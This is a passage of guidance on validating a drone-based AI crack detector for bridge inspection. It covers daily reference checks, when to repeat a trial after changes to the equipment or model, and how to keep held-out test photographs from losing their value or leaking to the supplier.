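Koshti and colleagues recommend a second kind of monitoring, using reference blocks with known flaws. They warn that inspectors have not always performed as well in the field as in testing, and add that regular readings from the same block can reveal a change in the equipment. A drone team can do something similar by photographing one accessible crack of known width at the start of each day. If the detector no longer marks it, the team can check for a dirty lens or a changed setting before flying the rest of the bridge.

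### When to repeat the trial

A trial result applies only to one version of the software, one way of taking photographs and one kind of structure. HSE's *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, a research report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes how people have misused such results by applying curves for pipes to flat plates, and curves for one type of weld to another. Applying the authority's figures to brick arches, painted concrete or a neighbour's prestressed beams would be a similar mistake.

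ENIQ considers a qualification of equipment and procedures valid indefinitely, unless the procedure, the equipment or a mandatory code changes. The body that judged the trial should review technical changes and decide what needs testing again. If experience on site differs from the trial, the operator should analyse why and update the file.

How much of the trial to repeat depends on the change:

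- **New camera, lens or flying distance:** fly the trial bridges again and use the existing hand survey, if it is recent enough for the cracks to be the same.
- **New version of the model or a new threshold:** run it on the stored trial photographs, which takes only computer time.
- **New type of structure or surface:** choose new bridges or buildings and survey them by hand.

The stored photographs become a less reliable test each time the authority uses them to choose between versions. If a supplier submits ten versions and the authority keeps the one with the best result, part of that version's lead will be luck with those cracks. The authority should also never give the supplier the photographs or a list of the missed cracks, because the supplier could train the next version on them. This is another reason for the yearly surveys, since every new bridge provides photographs that no version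 has been trained or tested on.
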